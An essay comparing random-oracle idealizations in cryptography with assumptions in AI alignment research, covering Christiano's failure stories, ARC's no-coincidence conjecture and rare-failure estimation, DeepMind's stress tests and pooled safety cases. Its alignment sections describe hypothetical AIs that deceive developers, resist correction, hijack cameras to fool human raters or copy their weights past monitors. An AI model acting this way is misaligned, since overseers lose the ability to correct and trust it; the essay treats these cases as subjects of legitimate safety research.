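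The trick works because the critic knew *f* when writing the protocol. A designer can prevent this by proposing a family of functions *f*ₛ, one for each seed *s* of *k* bits. Whoever sets up the system picks the seed at random and publishes it, so everyone, including the attacker, can compute *f*ₛ. The critic has to write the protocol before the seed is picked. A protocol that compares the oracle's answer with the output of one particular member of the family is harmless, because that member's seed will almost never be picked.

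### Why no family behaves like a random oracle

Canetti and colleagues then looked for a minimum requirement for a good family. People who use a random oracle expect that nobody can find an input whose output has some rare relation to it. A relation *R* between inputs and outputs is evasive if an efficient program with access to a random oracle has only a negligible probability of finding an *x* such that *x* and the oracle's answer satisfy *R*. For example, "the output is all zeros" is evasive, but "the output begins with a zero" is not, because about half of all inputs satisfy it.

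A family of functions *f*ₛ is correlation intractable if, for every evasive relation, an efficient program that is given the seed *s* still fails to find an *x* for which *x* and *f*ₛ(*x*) satisfy the relation.

No family has this property, and the proof takes only a few lines. For a given family, let *R* consist of the pairs

(*s*, *f*ₛ(*s*)),

one for each seed. The input is the seed of some function in the family, and the output is what that function returns on its own seed. The relation is evasive, because each input has at most one output that satisfies it, and a random oracle returns that output with negligible probability. But an attacker who knows *s* can submit *s* itself as the input, and the pair then satisfies the relation every time.

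This is a diagonal argument, in which a function receives its own description as input. It needs inputs that are long enough, or nearly long enough, to hold the seed. Canetti and colleagues extended it to some shorter inputs, but left open whether a family could pass the test for a single input and output when the seed is longer than the input and output combined.

They also report a positive result by Kobbi Nissim. For an evasive relation that is fixed in advance and efficiently recognizable, a designer can build a family that avoids it on inputs of a set length. The seed is a long list of random strings, and the function maps *x* to the first string on the list that does not satisfy the relation with *x*. The impossibility therefore applies to a family that has to serve every purpose, and one built for a single known purpose may still be good enough.

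### The altered signature scheme

Canetti and colleagues turn the relation into an attack by modifying a signature scheme that is secure with a random oracle. Before signing a message, the modified signer queries the oracle on it and checks whether the message and the answer satisfy *R*. If they do, the signer outputs the secret key. Otherwise it signs as usual. With a random oracle, nobody can find a message that passes this check, so the modified scheme is as secure as the original. When the family replaces the oracle, the seed becomes part of the public key. An attacker can then ask for a signature on the seed and receive the secret key.

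So far the trap defeats only one family, so a defender could keep the altered scheme and switch to another family. The second step is to build one trap that works against all of them. Each efficient family has a program that computes it, and all programs can be numbered. The signer now reads every message as a pair (*i*, *s*), runs program number *i* with seed *s* on the message, and triggers the trap if the result equals the oracle's answer. Whichever family the defender chooses, the attacker can write the number of its program into the message.

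The drawback is that the signer has to run any program the attacker names. Every efficient program has a polynomial limit on its running time, but no single polynomial covers them all. The signer therefore has to allow something like *n* to the power log *n* steps for an input of length *n*, which is too many to count as efficient. A counterexample that no efficient signer could run would not prove much.

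In the third step, Micali's short proofs make the signer fast again. The attacker runs the program and attaches a proof π that the program returns the required value, so the message becomes (*i*, *s*, π). The signer only checks the proof, which takes far less time than repeating a long computation. The attacker's work also stays manageable, because the attacker only has to run the hash function that the defender chose and prove the result.

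The counterexample holds even if Micali's proofs, which use a random oracle, become unreliable when a real function replaces the oracle. An unreliable proof system would let people prove false statements, but the attacker only has to prove a true one, and a correct proof of a true statement passes the check whatever function is used.

The finished scheme is secure with a random oracle but insecure when any efficient family of actual functions replaces the oracle. The theorem requires no unproved assumption for signatures, but for encryption it assumes that some secure scheme exists in the random oracle model. The same alteration works for practically any cryptographic application.

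Before this, many cryptographers believed that a random oracle proof at least excluded "structural flaws", so that any attack on the real scheme would have to exploit a weakness in the hash function. The theorem refutes that belief, since the altered scheme fails with every hash function. But Canetti and colleagues call their schemes "unnatural" and do not claim that any scheme in the literature has the same defect. The three disagreed about whether cryptographers should keep using random oracles. Because of later attacks on deployed proof systems, how far such failures spread is now a practical question.

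A designer can no longer conclude that a scheme is secure in use just because it is secure with a random oracle and uses a good hash function. The argument also needs the premise that this particular scheme does nothing harmful when its oracle has a short description. That premise is plausible for most schemes but hard to prove.

### Stories in which a training method fails

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, applies a similar standard to AI in *My research methodology* (2021). He worries that an AI might strategically deceive its developers and resist correction, which he calls egregious misalignment. Most proposed remedies depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they behave in new situations. Christiano wants a training method that avoids egregious misalignment whatever those facts turn out to be.

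In his research, he alternates between thinking of a training method and trying to tell a concrete story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI or costs too much to compete with ordinary training. If the story contradicts nothing he knows about the world, he rejects the method and looks for another, even if the story is unlikely.

One method Christiano rejected relies on human feedback. An AI learns to predict what a set of cameras would show under each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video they rate highest. In his story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. Under some plan, the AI would quietly take control of the cameras and make them show a fake future more attractive than any real one. Because the AI searches for high ratings, it finds that plan.

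An obvious improvement is to give the raters AI assistants, as debate and related methods do. The story in which this fails involves events off camera, such as code running on a distant computer. The AI learned to predict them by searching through an enormous number of possible models of physics, and nobody can divide that search into steps small enough for an assistant to check. The developers cannot reliably ask the resulting model about the events that matter, but if they discard it, they lose to competitors who use it.

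Christiano then considered training the AI to find a model of the world that people can understand. He imagined an AI that predicts human behaviour by simulating atoms, with no explicit concept of a person. This time the story was inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. But the difficulty remained in a milder case, where the AI reasons with concepts that are unfamiliar to people.

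This procedure also produces assumptions. When a story conflicts with something developers could reasonably rely on, Christiano may write the latter down as an assumption and discard every story that violates it. Readers can then see which failures the assumption excludes and ask whether it is true.

The centre's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Christiano wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu in December 2021, presented the method as a game between a builder and a breaker. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief might replace the diamond with a picture held in front of the camera. The AI's internal model may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The builder wants to train a "reporter" that extracts this information and answers questions truthfully.

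The builder can train the reporter only on questions to which people know the answers. The breaker replies that two kinds of reporter would do well on those questions. The honest reporter translates what the AI's model contains, and the other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. They give the same answers throughout training but different answers when somebody fools the camera. The builder proposes many ways to favour the honest reporter, and the breaker finds a counterexample to each.

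These cases are weaker than the altered signature scheme, which fails with every real hash function. The breaker shows only that a method fails if training produces a certain kind of model. A cryptographer with a bad hash function can pick another, but AI developers have less choice because they cannot yet tell which kind of model their training has produced.

Alignment researchers also have no agreed procedure for settling disagreements about whether a story is consistent. Christiano admits that his problem statement is "incredibly imprecise", since it depends on what counts as a plausible story. By contrast, anyone with the training can check the proof by Canetti and colleagues.

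### The no-coincidence conjecture

After *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the centre increasingly worked on explaining a network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This can succeed in every case only if surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested such a principle for mathematics, that any apparently outrageous coincidence has a reason. If 11 percent of the digits of π were threes, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

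The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, states this as a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. A reversible circuit is a network of logic gates that can each be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let *C* be such a circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, and let *P*(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

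For a circuit that behaves like a random shuffle of its inputs, this would be an astonishing accident. There are *N* = 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᴺ ≈ exp(−2ⁿ).

With *n* = 10, where the circuit handles only 30 bits, this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit, for example, does have the property, because an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones.

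The conjecture is that there is a verifier *V*, a program that runs in polynomial time and takes a circuit *C* and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every circuit *C* with property *P*, some advice π of polynomial length makes *V* accept;
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes *V* accept.

The advice serves as an explanation. For the bit-flipping circuit, it could be the fact that each output bit is the opposite of an input bit. Unlike a proof, the advice may lead *V* to accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as these are rare among random circuits. If the second condition covered all circuits without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP would mean that whenever a puzzle of a very general kind has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

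Neyman's group broke two earlier versions of the conjecture before settling on this one. The first concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could pass that test without any explanation by trying a few random inputs. Many natural ways of generating random circuits also produce circuits with constant output, so the supposed coincidence was common. The second version made sampling useless but kept the problem with random circuits, which the current version fixes by using reversible circuits.

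A trained network's low error would be an outrageous coincidence in a random network. If the conjecture is true, it supports the hope that this low error also has an explanation that a program can use. The centre doesn't need people to understand the explanation. Few alignment proposals come with such a clear account of what would count against them. If the conjecture is false, Neyman writes, the centre may lose faith in this kind of explanation and change direction.

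The conjecture rests on an assumption from cryptography, that random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles. Jacob Hilton, also of the centre, thinks the part the conjecture needs is very likely true, and says the researchers would probably have to abandon the conjecture if that part failed. Experiments with small reversible circuits also provide some evidence. Neyman reports that the circuits with property *P* had a structure that made it obvious why they had it, but small circuits have little room for a reason that is hard to find.

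By Naor's standard, the conjecture is hard to refute. Disproving it would also prove that P and NP differ, because a suitable verifier would exist if P equaled NP. The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. The centre suspects that, if true, it would be independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. A claim that a specific verifier *V* works would be easier to challenge. A critic who found advice that *V* accepts for clearly more than 1 percent of a large random sample of circuits would have strong evidence against the claim, and others could check each piece of advice by running *V*.

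*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture's 99 percent can be brought as close as anyone likes to the share of random circuits that lack the property, although the verifier may become much slower. This does not settle the conjecture. The paper's author leans towards thinking it false, and a researcher at the centre replied that he saw no reason yet to believe the extra assumption.

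The other result concerns neural networks rather than circuits. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) prove that, with a natural choice of settings, a wide network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs exactly when its activation function has an average of zero over normally distributed inputs. The activation function is the simple nonlinear rule that each unit applies. Two common choices are tanh, which meets the condition, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and meets the condition only after a shift. The result matters because a pattern in the outputs is surprising only if they would otherwise be close to independent.

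### Estimating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center now plans to use such explanations to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), in which Michael Winer speaks only for himself, describes the intended steps. Developers would record each new structure as it appears in the weights during training. They would give this record as advice to an estimator, which would calculate the probability of catastrophic behaviour. Then they would train the model to make that probability acceptably small.

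Ordinary testing estimates a probability by running the model many times, which is impractical for very rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this chance by ordinary testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million.

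The saving depends on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Winer wants to break a network into pieces that "can't conspire against you", and admits that independence can fail. The centre holds that every such failure has a reason, which somebody could add to the advice. The programme relies on the no-coincidence principle for this claim.

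The centre judges its success by the matching sampling principle, which Hilton presented as a conjecture in the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*. Under this conjecture, every network design has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has a short explanation, such that the estimator does at least as well as sampling. For a tolerance of ε, the estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error may be at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.

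The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the centre has not formally defined. The idea is that its estimates never rely on untested behaviour resembling tested behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with *n*-bit inputs predicts an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation of the outputs would give 100/2ⁿ, because it would count the hundred known cases and leave its estimate for the rest at 0.

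The principle as first written had a loophole, because the "explanation" could contain the answer. The centre closed it by requiring good estimates on randomly chosen questions about the network.

Cryptography poses a more serious obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that obfuscation can hide everything useful about a program except its inputs and outputs. If somebody obfuscated a network's weights, an explanation might exist, but no efficient analysis of the weights could find it. Winer therefore wants to watch training, when the structure first appears.

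In this version of the principle, an explaining program runs alongside training and takes about as long, which would roughly double the computation. The estimator cannot always verify the explaining program's output and has to rely on it. The centre accepts this because the guarantee would cover the whole procedure, averaged over the randomness in training. The safety argument would then depend on the premise that the training record captures every structure that matters.

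### Random weights as an assumption

The most developed part of the programme is an estimator for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output over normally distributed inputs. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of random weights and then applies an activation function.

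Their method starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it, without ever running the network on an input. The description consists of statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The method keeps cumulants up to some order *K*, mostly ignores the rest, and takes the answer from the means at the last layer.

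For networks of width *n* and fixed depth, with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that

average over weights of (estimate − true value)² = *O*(ε²).

When ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*², the calculation takes time proportional to *n*/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² for the same accuracy. In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, its best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4.

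The results for rare events are more relevant to the centre's purpose. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30 percent. Drawing that many samples would usually not produce a single case of the event.

All these guarantees are averages over randomly drawn weights, so they allow exceptions. If the mean squared error is at most ε², up to one network in a hundred could have an error above 10ε. That may be tolerable for someone who draws a network at random, but AI developers train their networks, and trained weights are extremely rare among random ones. To apply the theorem to a developer's model, one has to assume that the model resembles a typical random network in every respect that affects the estimate.

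There are reasons to doubt this. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that some of the high-order cumulants the method drops can become much more important in a trained network. Wu and colleagues may have already run into this problem when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because a partly trained network is no longer random.

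The centre compares its theorem to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the advice after each training step. Wu and colleagues list trained networks and adversarially chosen networks as open problems. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimators, also for random networks.

Winer hopes to turn worst cases into average ones by describing a trained network's weights as a typical draw from a more structured distribution. Averaging over that distribution would then be reasonable, provided the description left out nothing important. But the centre doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and Winer says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

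### Methods that might work on real models

Many people tell Christiano that his failure stories involve unrealistic networks. Nobody expects training to produce an AI that simulates physics at a low level or reasons purely from a list of axioms. His standard would rule out a method that fails only on such networks, even though it might work on every model anyone builds.

Christiano replies that the thinking of capable models will be messy but will include steps similar to logical deduction and physical modelling. He has seen no alignment method that works because a model is complicated, so he doubts that a method that fails on simple thinking will succeed on complex thinking. A larger model is more likely to have some part that is easy to understand, but also more likely to have parts that are not. He also considers the worst case because thinking of one failure story is often faster than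 finding out how a method behaves in practice.

This is a good argument for using the worst case to choose research problems, but a less convincing one for using it to choose safeguards. Christiano put the chance of finding a method that passes his test at 25 to 50 percent, and thought there was about an even chance that theory would produce no big insights and only experiments would matter. He doesn't expect a literal proof of safety, and wants theoretical and experimental work to continue side by side. A safeguard that fails in his stories could still prevent many accidents with existing models.

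How strictly we judge an assumption should depend on whether anything is searching for exceptions to it. The attacker in the altered signature scheme looks for the one message that triggers the flaw, so the message's rarity is no protection. Training can likewise find the rare plan that fools human raters, because such plans earn high ratings. When nothing selects for the exceptions, an assumption that holds on average is often good enough.

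The centre makes the same distinction in its plans for real-world data. Analysing a network's weights cannot reveal how often people ask for help with homework, so Winer accepts learning this from samples. Training has optimized the model to look good, and perhaps to deceive, but nothing has optimized real-world data in that way. The distinction is less clear for a public chatbot, because some users write requests designed to make it fail.

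## The view that a declared idealization is useful evidence

No hash function is a random oracle, and Canetti and colleagues built schemes that are secure with a random oracle but fail with any real function in its place. Cryptographers kept using random oracles. The security proofs for OAEP and PSS, Bellare and Rogaway's standard methods of encrypting and signing with RSA, both use one. Defenders of the practice hold that a false idealization can still be evidence if its users declare it and check the real components in other ways. Some alignment researchers now reason about training and human oversight in the same way.

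### The alternative in 1993

The original case for the random oracle was practical. Encryption schemes with full security proofs existed, but they were slow. They relied on a trapdoor permutation *f*, which anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse, and typically applied it once for every bit of the message. Engineers instead mixed the message with random padding and applied *f* once to the result. The usual ways of padding did not guarantee that the message stayed hidden.

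Bellare and Rogaway offered a scheme that also applies *f* only once. To send a message *x*, the sender picks a random value *r* and transmits the pair

*f*(*r*), *G*(*r*) ⊕ *x*.

Here *G* is a random oracle whose answers are as long as the message *x*, and ⊕ flips the bits of *x* where *G*(*r*) has a 1. The receiver reverses *f* to recover *r*, looks up *G*(*r*) and flips the same bits back.

The proof requires the reduction to see the eavesdropper's queries to the oracle *G*. If the eavesdropper has never queried *G* on *r*, it knows nothing about *G*(*r*), so the second half of the pair looks random to it. If it has queried *G* on *r*, it has inverted *f*, and the reduction can find *r* by applying *f* to each query until the result matches *f*(*r*). With a real hash function, the reduction has no queries to read, because the eavesdropper computes the function privately. The eavesdropper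 might also learn something about the function's output on *r* without ever finding *r*.

Bellare and Rogaway argued that "significant assurance benefits" remain after a real function replaces the oracle. Douglas Stinson's note *The Random Oracle Model* explains these benefits. A proof in this model rules out every attack that treats the hash function as a black box, so a successful attacker has to exploit how the function computes its answers.

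Bellare and Rogaway made the method conditional on the designer choosing the hash function with care. They did not think that MD5 or SHA, the common choices of the time, were good enough unmodified. Anyone who knows the MD5 hash of a secret text, and the text's length, can compute the hash of that text with certain additions at the end. A random oracle's answers are not related in this way. They suggested remedies such as cutting off part of the output and hashing two copies of the text joined together.

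Another condition was that the protocol be "independent" of the hash function, which rules out traps designed for a particular function. But Bellare and Rogaway did not define independence. The altered signature scheme of 1998 appears to meet the condition, since its description mentions no particular hash function, yet it fails with every hash function.

### One theorem, three conclusions

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi could not agree on what their theorem meant for practice, so each wrote a separate conclusion to the paper.

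Canetti concluded that the random oracle is a bad abstraction, though he did not object to abstraction in general. Cryptographers routinely treat each computer on a network as running one simple program, ignoring the operating system and the user interface. A protocol that is secure under that simplification has some secure implementation in practice, even if engineers struggle to find it. Security with a random oracle does not guarantee that such an implementation exists, because anyone can add the trap from the altered signature scheme to practically any protocol.

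He also pointed out that the reduction is lost. Suppose a protocol is secure with a random oracle if the Diffie–Hellman problem, a standard problem about powers modulo a prime, is hard. If somebody breaks every real version of the protocol, they can't necessarily solve the Diffie–Hellman problem, because the attack might work only when the oracle is gone. So the win-win argument for provable security no longer applies, and people again have to decide separately whether to trust each protocol.

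Goldreich accepted the random oracle only as a sanity check, for rejecting schemes that are insecure even with an ideal hash function. He denied that passing this check is evidence about a scheme's security in practice. He thought readers misunderstood this so badly that, for the time being, researchers should leave random-oracle proofs out of their papers.

Halevi had hoped for a theorem that would explain why random oracle schemes do so well in practice, and the result left him uneasy. He considered three explanations for their success. The first was luck, which he dismissed. The second was that the schemes are insecure and nobody has found the attacks yet. He took this more seriously, since a random oracle proof rules out the attacks that are usually easiest to find, but he thought it would become less plausible with every year that passed without an attack. The third was that the published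 schemes share some feature that makes it safe to replace the oracle with a real hash function. Such a feature is hard to identify because it has to distinguish each scheme from an altered version that looks almost the same.

Halevi nevertheless called the method a very useful "engineering tool", and said he would much rather see standards built on schemes with random oracle proofs than on schemes with no proof. His argument compares the options a standards committee has, whereas Canetti and Goldreich were asking what the proof establishes about one scheme. Even if it establishes nothing, Halevi's preference can still make sense. But his comparison is less helpful to someone who could also choose to deploy neither scheme.

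### What happened when designers removed the oracle

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes defended the random oracle more firmly in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). They found it encouraging that the theorem's counterexamples were all contrived. If capable people looking for failures could produce only schemes that no engineer would build, perhaps ordinary schemes were safe. In a 2015 retrospective, they still found no evidence that needing a random oracle in a proof indicates a weakness in the real protocol. They also described several schemes whose designers, in removing the oracle, introduced weaknesses that the older schemes lacked.

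One of these is a signature scheme that Rosario Gennaro, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin published in 1999, the year after the theorem that Halevi helped to prove. Let *h* be the hash of the message, and let *N* be the product of two secret primes. In an ordinary RSA signature, the signer publishes *N* and an exponent *e*, and the signature is a number σ with

σᵉ = *h* mod *N*.

The proof for this scheme needs *h* to come from a random oracle. Gennaro, Halevi and Rabin moved the hash into the exponent. The signer publishes *N* and a fixed number *s*, and a signature is a number σ with

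σʰ = *s* mod *N*.

Their proof needs no random oracle. It rests mainly on the strong RSA assumption, which holds that nobody given *N* and *s* can find an exponent greater than 1 and a matching root of *s*. The hash function must also be "division intractable", meaning that nobody can find a message whose hash divides the product of the hashes of other messages. Otherwise, a forger could easily find a new message whose hash *h* divides the hash *k* of a message already signed. Raising the existing signature to the power *k*/*h* would then give a valid signature on the new message.

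The weakness that Koblitz and Menezes describe involves no forgery. Suppose Alice has signed a message, and a thief wants to pass the signature off as their own. The thief chooses a new modulus *N*′ with known factors, computes

*s*′ = σʰ mod *N*′,

and publishes the pair *N*′, *s*′ as a public key. Alice's signature on Alice's message is now also valid under the thief's key. With toy numbers, let *N* = 253, *s* = 3 and *h* = 7. Alice's signature is 236, because 236⁷ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 253. The thief picks *N*′ = 581, finds that 236⁷ leaves a remainder of 313, and publishes 581 and 313.

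This could matter if Alice had submitted a signed but anonymous entry to a competition and the winner had to present the matching key. The security proof remains correct, because it shows only that nobody can sign a new message under Alice's key. With ordinary RSA signatures and a fixed exponent, the thief would need a modulus that divides σᵉ − *h* and has a suitable form, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. Ordinary RSA has the same problem if users may choose their own exponents. Signing the public key along with the message prevents the attack.

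In 2000 Jean-Sébastien Coron and David Naccache showed that the replacement assumption, division intractability, was also easier to break than its proposers had conjectured. To match the security of 1,024-bit RSA, the hash needed to be about 1,024 bits long, rather than the 512 bits the designers had suggested.

So a scheme that removes an idealization may rely on a property that few people have studied, and its altered structure may create problems that nobody thought to define. But the case doesn't show that the random oracle protects against duplicate-key attacks. The standard definition of a secure signature doesn't cover these attacks, with or without an oracle, and the older scheme resists this one because of how it uses its exponent.

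The claim that no practical scheme had been broken also depends on what counts as a fair test. Stinson's note limits the claim to schemes used with a "good" hash function and gives SHA-1 as an example. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. If people call a hash function good only until an attack succeeds, no attack can count against the random oracle. Koblitz and Menezes's review also predates the 2025 attack on a proof system of a kind used in practice.

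### Whether a passed check is evidence

*On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) had already answered the first of Koblitz and Menezes's papers. Goldreich objected to taking reassurance from the fact that the known counterexamples were contrived. He argued that researchers may have produced no natural counterexample because they never looked for one, and said that he had not looked himself. He added that a contrived example often makes a conceptual problem clearer than a realistic one, whose details get in the way.

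He also doubted that the distinction between contrived and natural would last. It once seemed too generous to assume that an adversary could get texts of its choice decrypted, but such attacks later harmed real systems. In 1998, for example, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt a protected web session by sending the server about a million altered messages and observing which ones it rejected as badly formed.

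Goldreich objects mainly to the step from the ideal scheme to the real one. Koblitz and Menezes trust the statement "this scheme is secure with a random oracle" because somebody proved it. They then trust a different statement, about a scheme with a real hash function, because they feel the change is minor. Yet they cannot say which property of the oracle the proof uses, so they cannot know whether the real function has it. He thinks intuition is especially unreliable here because the designer has to anticipate an adversary who acts later and looks for whatever the designer overlooked.

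Goldreich compared the random oracle to the bronze serpent in the Bible, which Moses made on God's instructions and King Hezekiah later destroyed because people had begun to worship it. He wanted cryptographers to abolish the model, or at least to warn readers that a scheme's security in the model gives no indication of whether it is secure outside it.

This is right as a claim about proof, but as a claim about evidence it is hard to reconcile with his own view that the check weeds out bad designs. Suppose that 50 of 100 proposed schemes are secure in use, and that all 50 pass the check, along with 20 of the insecure ones. A scheme picked at random from the 100 has a 50 percent chance of being secure, while one picked from the 70 that passed has a chance of 50/70, or about 71 percent. Passing is therefore evidence of security whenever insecure schemes fail more often than secure ones.

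The strength of the evidence depends on the number 20, which I made up for the example. Nobody has measured it for real schemes.

The calculation also assumes that the schemes' designers are not trying to exploit the gap between the oracle and the hash function. Altered schemes like those of 1998 always pass the check, so if the pool contains many of them, passing is very weak evidence that a scheme is secure.

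### Simplified models in alignment

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, argued in an October 2025 talk that alignment needs more deliberately simplified models. He was then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and Edmund Lau wrote the talk up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* (2026). Physicists joke about assuming a spherical cow, and economists assume perfectly rational agents. Such models are "deliberately, usefully wrong". They isolate one feature of a messy system so that researchers can prove something about it and then check whether the insight holds in the full system.

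He also argues that an obstacle in the simple model probably exists somewhere in the real system too. For example, AI companies try hard to automate away human feedback, but their researchers still spot-check data and outputs, so human bias remains a problem even in a heavily automated process.

Experiments can also expose an obstacle that theorists then add to the model. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several flaws in the rules, but could not fix the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can find. Irving says that this problem is easy to describe in theory now that somebody has seen it.

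Irving has since co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that brings together researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to initially raise $100–150 million. Its founders think the experimental work at AI companies is unlikely to give confidence in a superintelligent system before somebody trains it, and they want theory to supply some of that confidence.

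One of Resolution's aims is an asymptotic guarantee, a theorem that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't intend to do so either. It will prove the theorem from assumptions about training, then try to make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible. The founders want to draw confidence from the result "even if the hypotheses of the theorems don't strictly hold".

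This closely resembles the random oracle method, including the unproved last step. But Bellare and Rogaway had already proved their theorems when they asked people to trust the method. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that an oversight method of the sort companies use would keep working with superintelligent models.

An asymptotic guarantee also doesn't specify how much training data is enough. If the chance of unsafe behaviour falls as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, then 10,000 examples bring it down to 1 percent. If it falls as 1/log *n*, reaching 1 percent takes about 10⁴³ examples, more than anyone will ever have. Both rates satisfy the theorem. Goldreich makes a related point about cryptography, where stating exactly what resources each side needs is more cumbersome than the usual asymptotic treatment but shows how much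 a reduction requires.

Resolution plans to check its theorems by using different fields to fill one another's gaps and by following theory with experiments. Learning theory, for instance, might show whether training can reach the honest equilibrium that game theory predicts for debate. Resolution's founders call their proofs "toy" and say that another experiment could always add to the confidence a proof gives.

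Irving says that current models lose accuracy after a couple of rounds of debate, so nobody can test the long exchanges that the theory describes. For now, most of the experiments that would show whether the idealization is harmless cannot be run.

### Assumptions with a red team attached

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prefer methods that developers can quickly add to existing training. They concede that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time. They also list the background assumptions behind this choice and what follows from each.

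Their argument depends most on approximate continuity, the assumption that AI capabilities will not jump by a large amount when the computing power and research effort behind them increase gradually. Progress may still be very fast in calendar time. If the assumption holds, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and discover mistaken beliefs before the next generation makes them dangerous. They also don't need a method that works for arbitrarily capable systems. If the assumption fails, a model could arrive with abilities that no earlier test had covered.

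For more specific assumptions, Shah and colleagues propose alignment stress tests, in which a red team tries to show that an assumption in the safety plan is false. The result is evidence about whether developers can rely on that assumption. When the assumption concerns people who misuse a model, the red team gets extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in more effort than a company's testers. Shah and colleagues also recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, because the builders may share blind spots.

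This is better than only declaring an assumption. You can't learn from a random oracle proof where to attack, but a developer who writes "our monitor catches attempts to copy the model's weights" has given a red team a target. The method is weaker for an assumption such as continuity, which no red team can test in advance, so developers can only watch for signs that it is failing.

Shah and colleagues also describe four types of argument for a model's alignment. A developer may argue that the model is unable to cause severe harm, that supervision would catch harmful outputs in time, that training gave the model no incentive to pursue unintended goals, or that people understand the model's internal workings well enough to certify it. They expect the argument from inability to stop working soon and think the argument from understanding is a long way off.

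### Pooling imperfect arguments

A developer can combine such arguments in one safety case, as Anthropic does in its risk report. If three separate arguments each support the same conclusion, the case fails only if all three arguments fail.

Suppose each argument fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 percent. Three mediocre arguments have become a strong case, which is why developers like to pool them.

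Now suppose that a single flaw, present with probability 5 percent, would defeat all three. The case then fails at least 5 percent of the time, however good the arguments are otherwise. To keep each argument's overall failure rate at 10 percent, let each also fail independently with probability *q* when the shared flaw is absent. Then 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.1, so *q* is about 0.053, and the chance that all three fail is

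0.05 + 0.95*q*³ ≈ 0.0501.

This is about fifty times the figure for independent arguments, although each argument is exactly as reliable as before. Adding more arguments with the same weakness barely helps:

| Chance of a flaw that defeats every argument | Three arguments all fail | Six arguments all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

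To claim a failure rate of 0.1 percent, a developer therefore has to show that the chance of a shared flaw is below 0.1 percent. That is a demanding claim about flaws people have not thought of, and tests of the individual arguments provide little evidence for it.

Software engineers have tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers or teams wrote versions of the same program without working together. On a million test inputs, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

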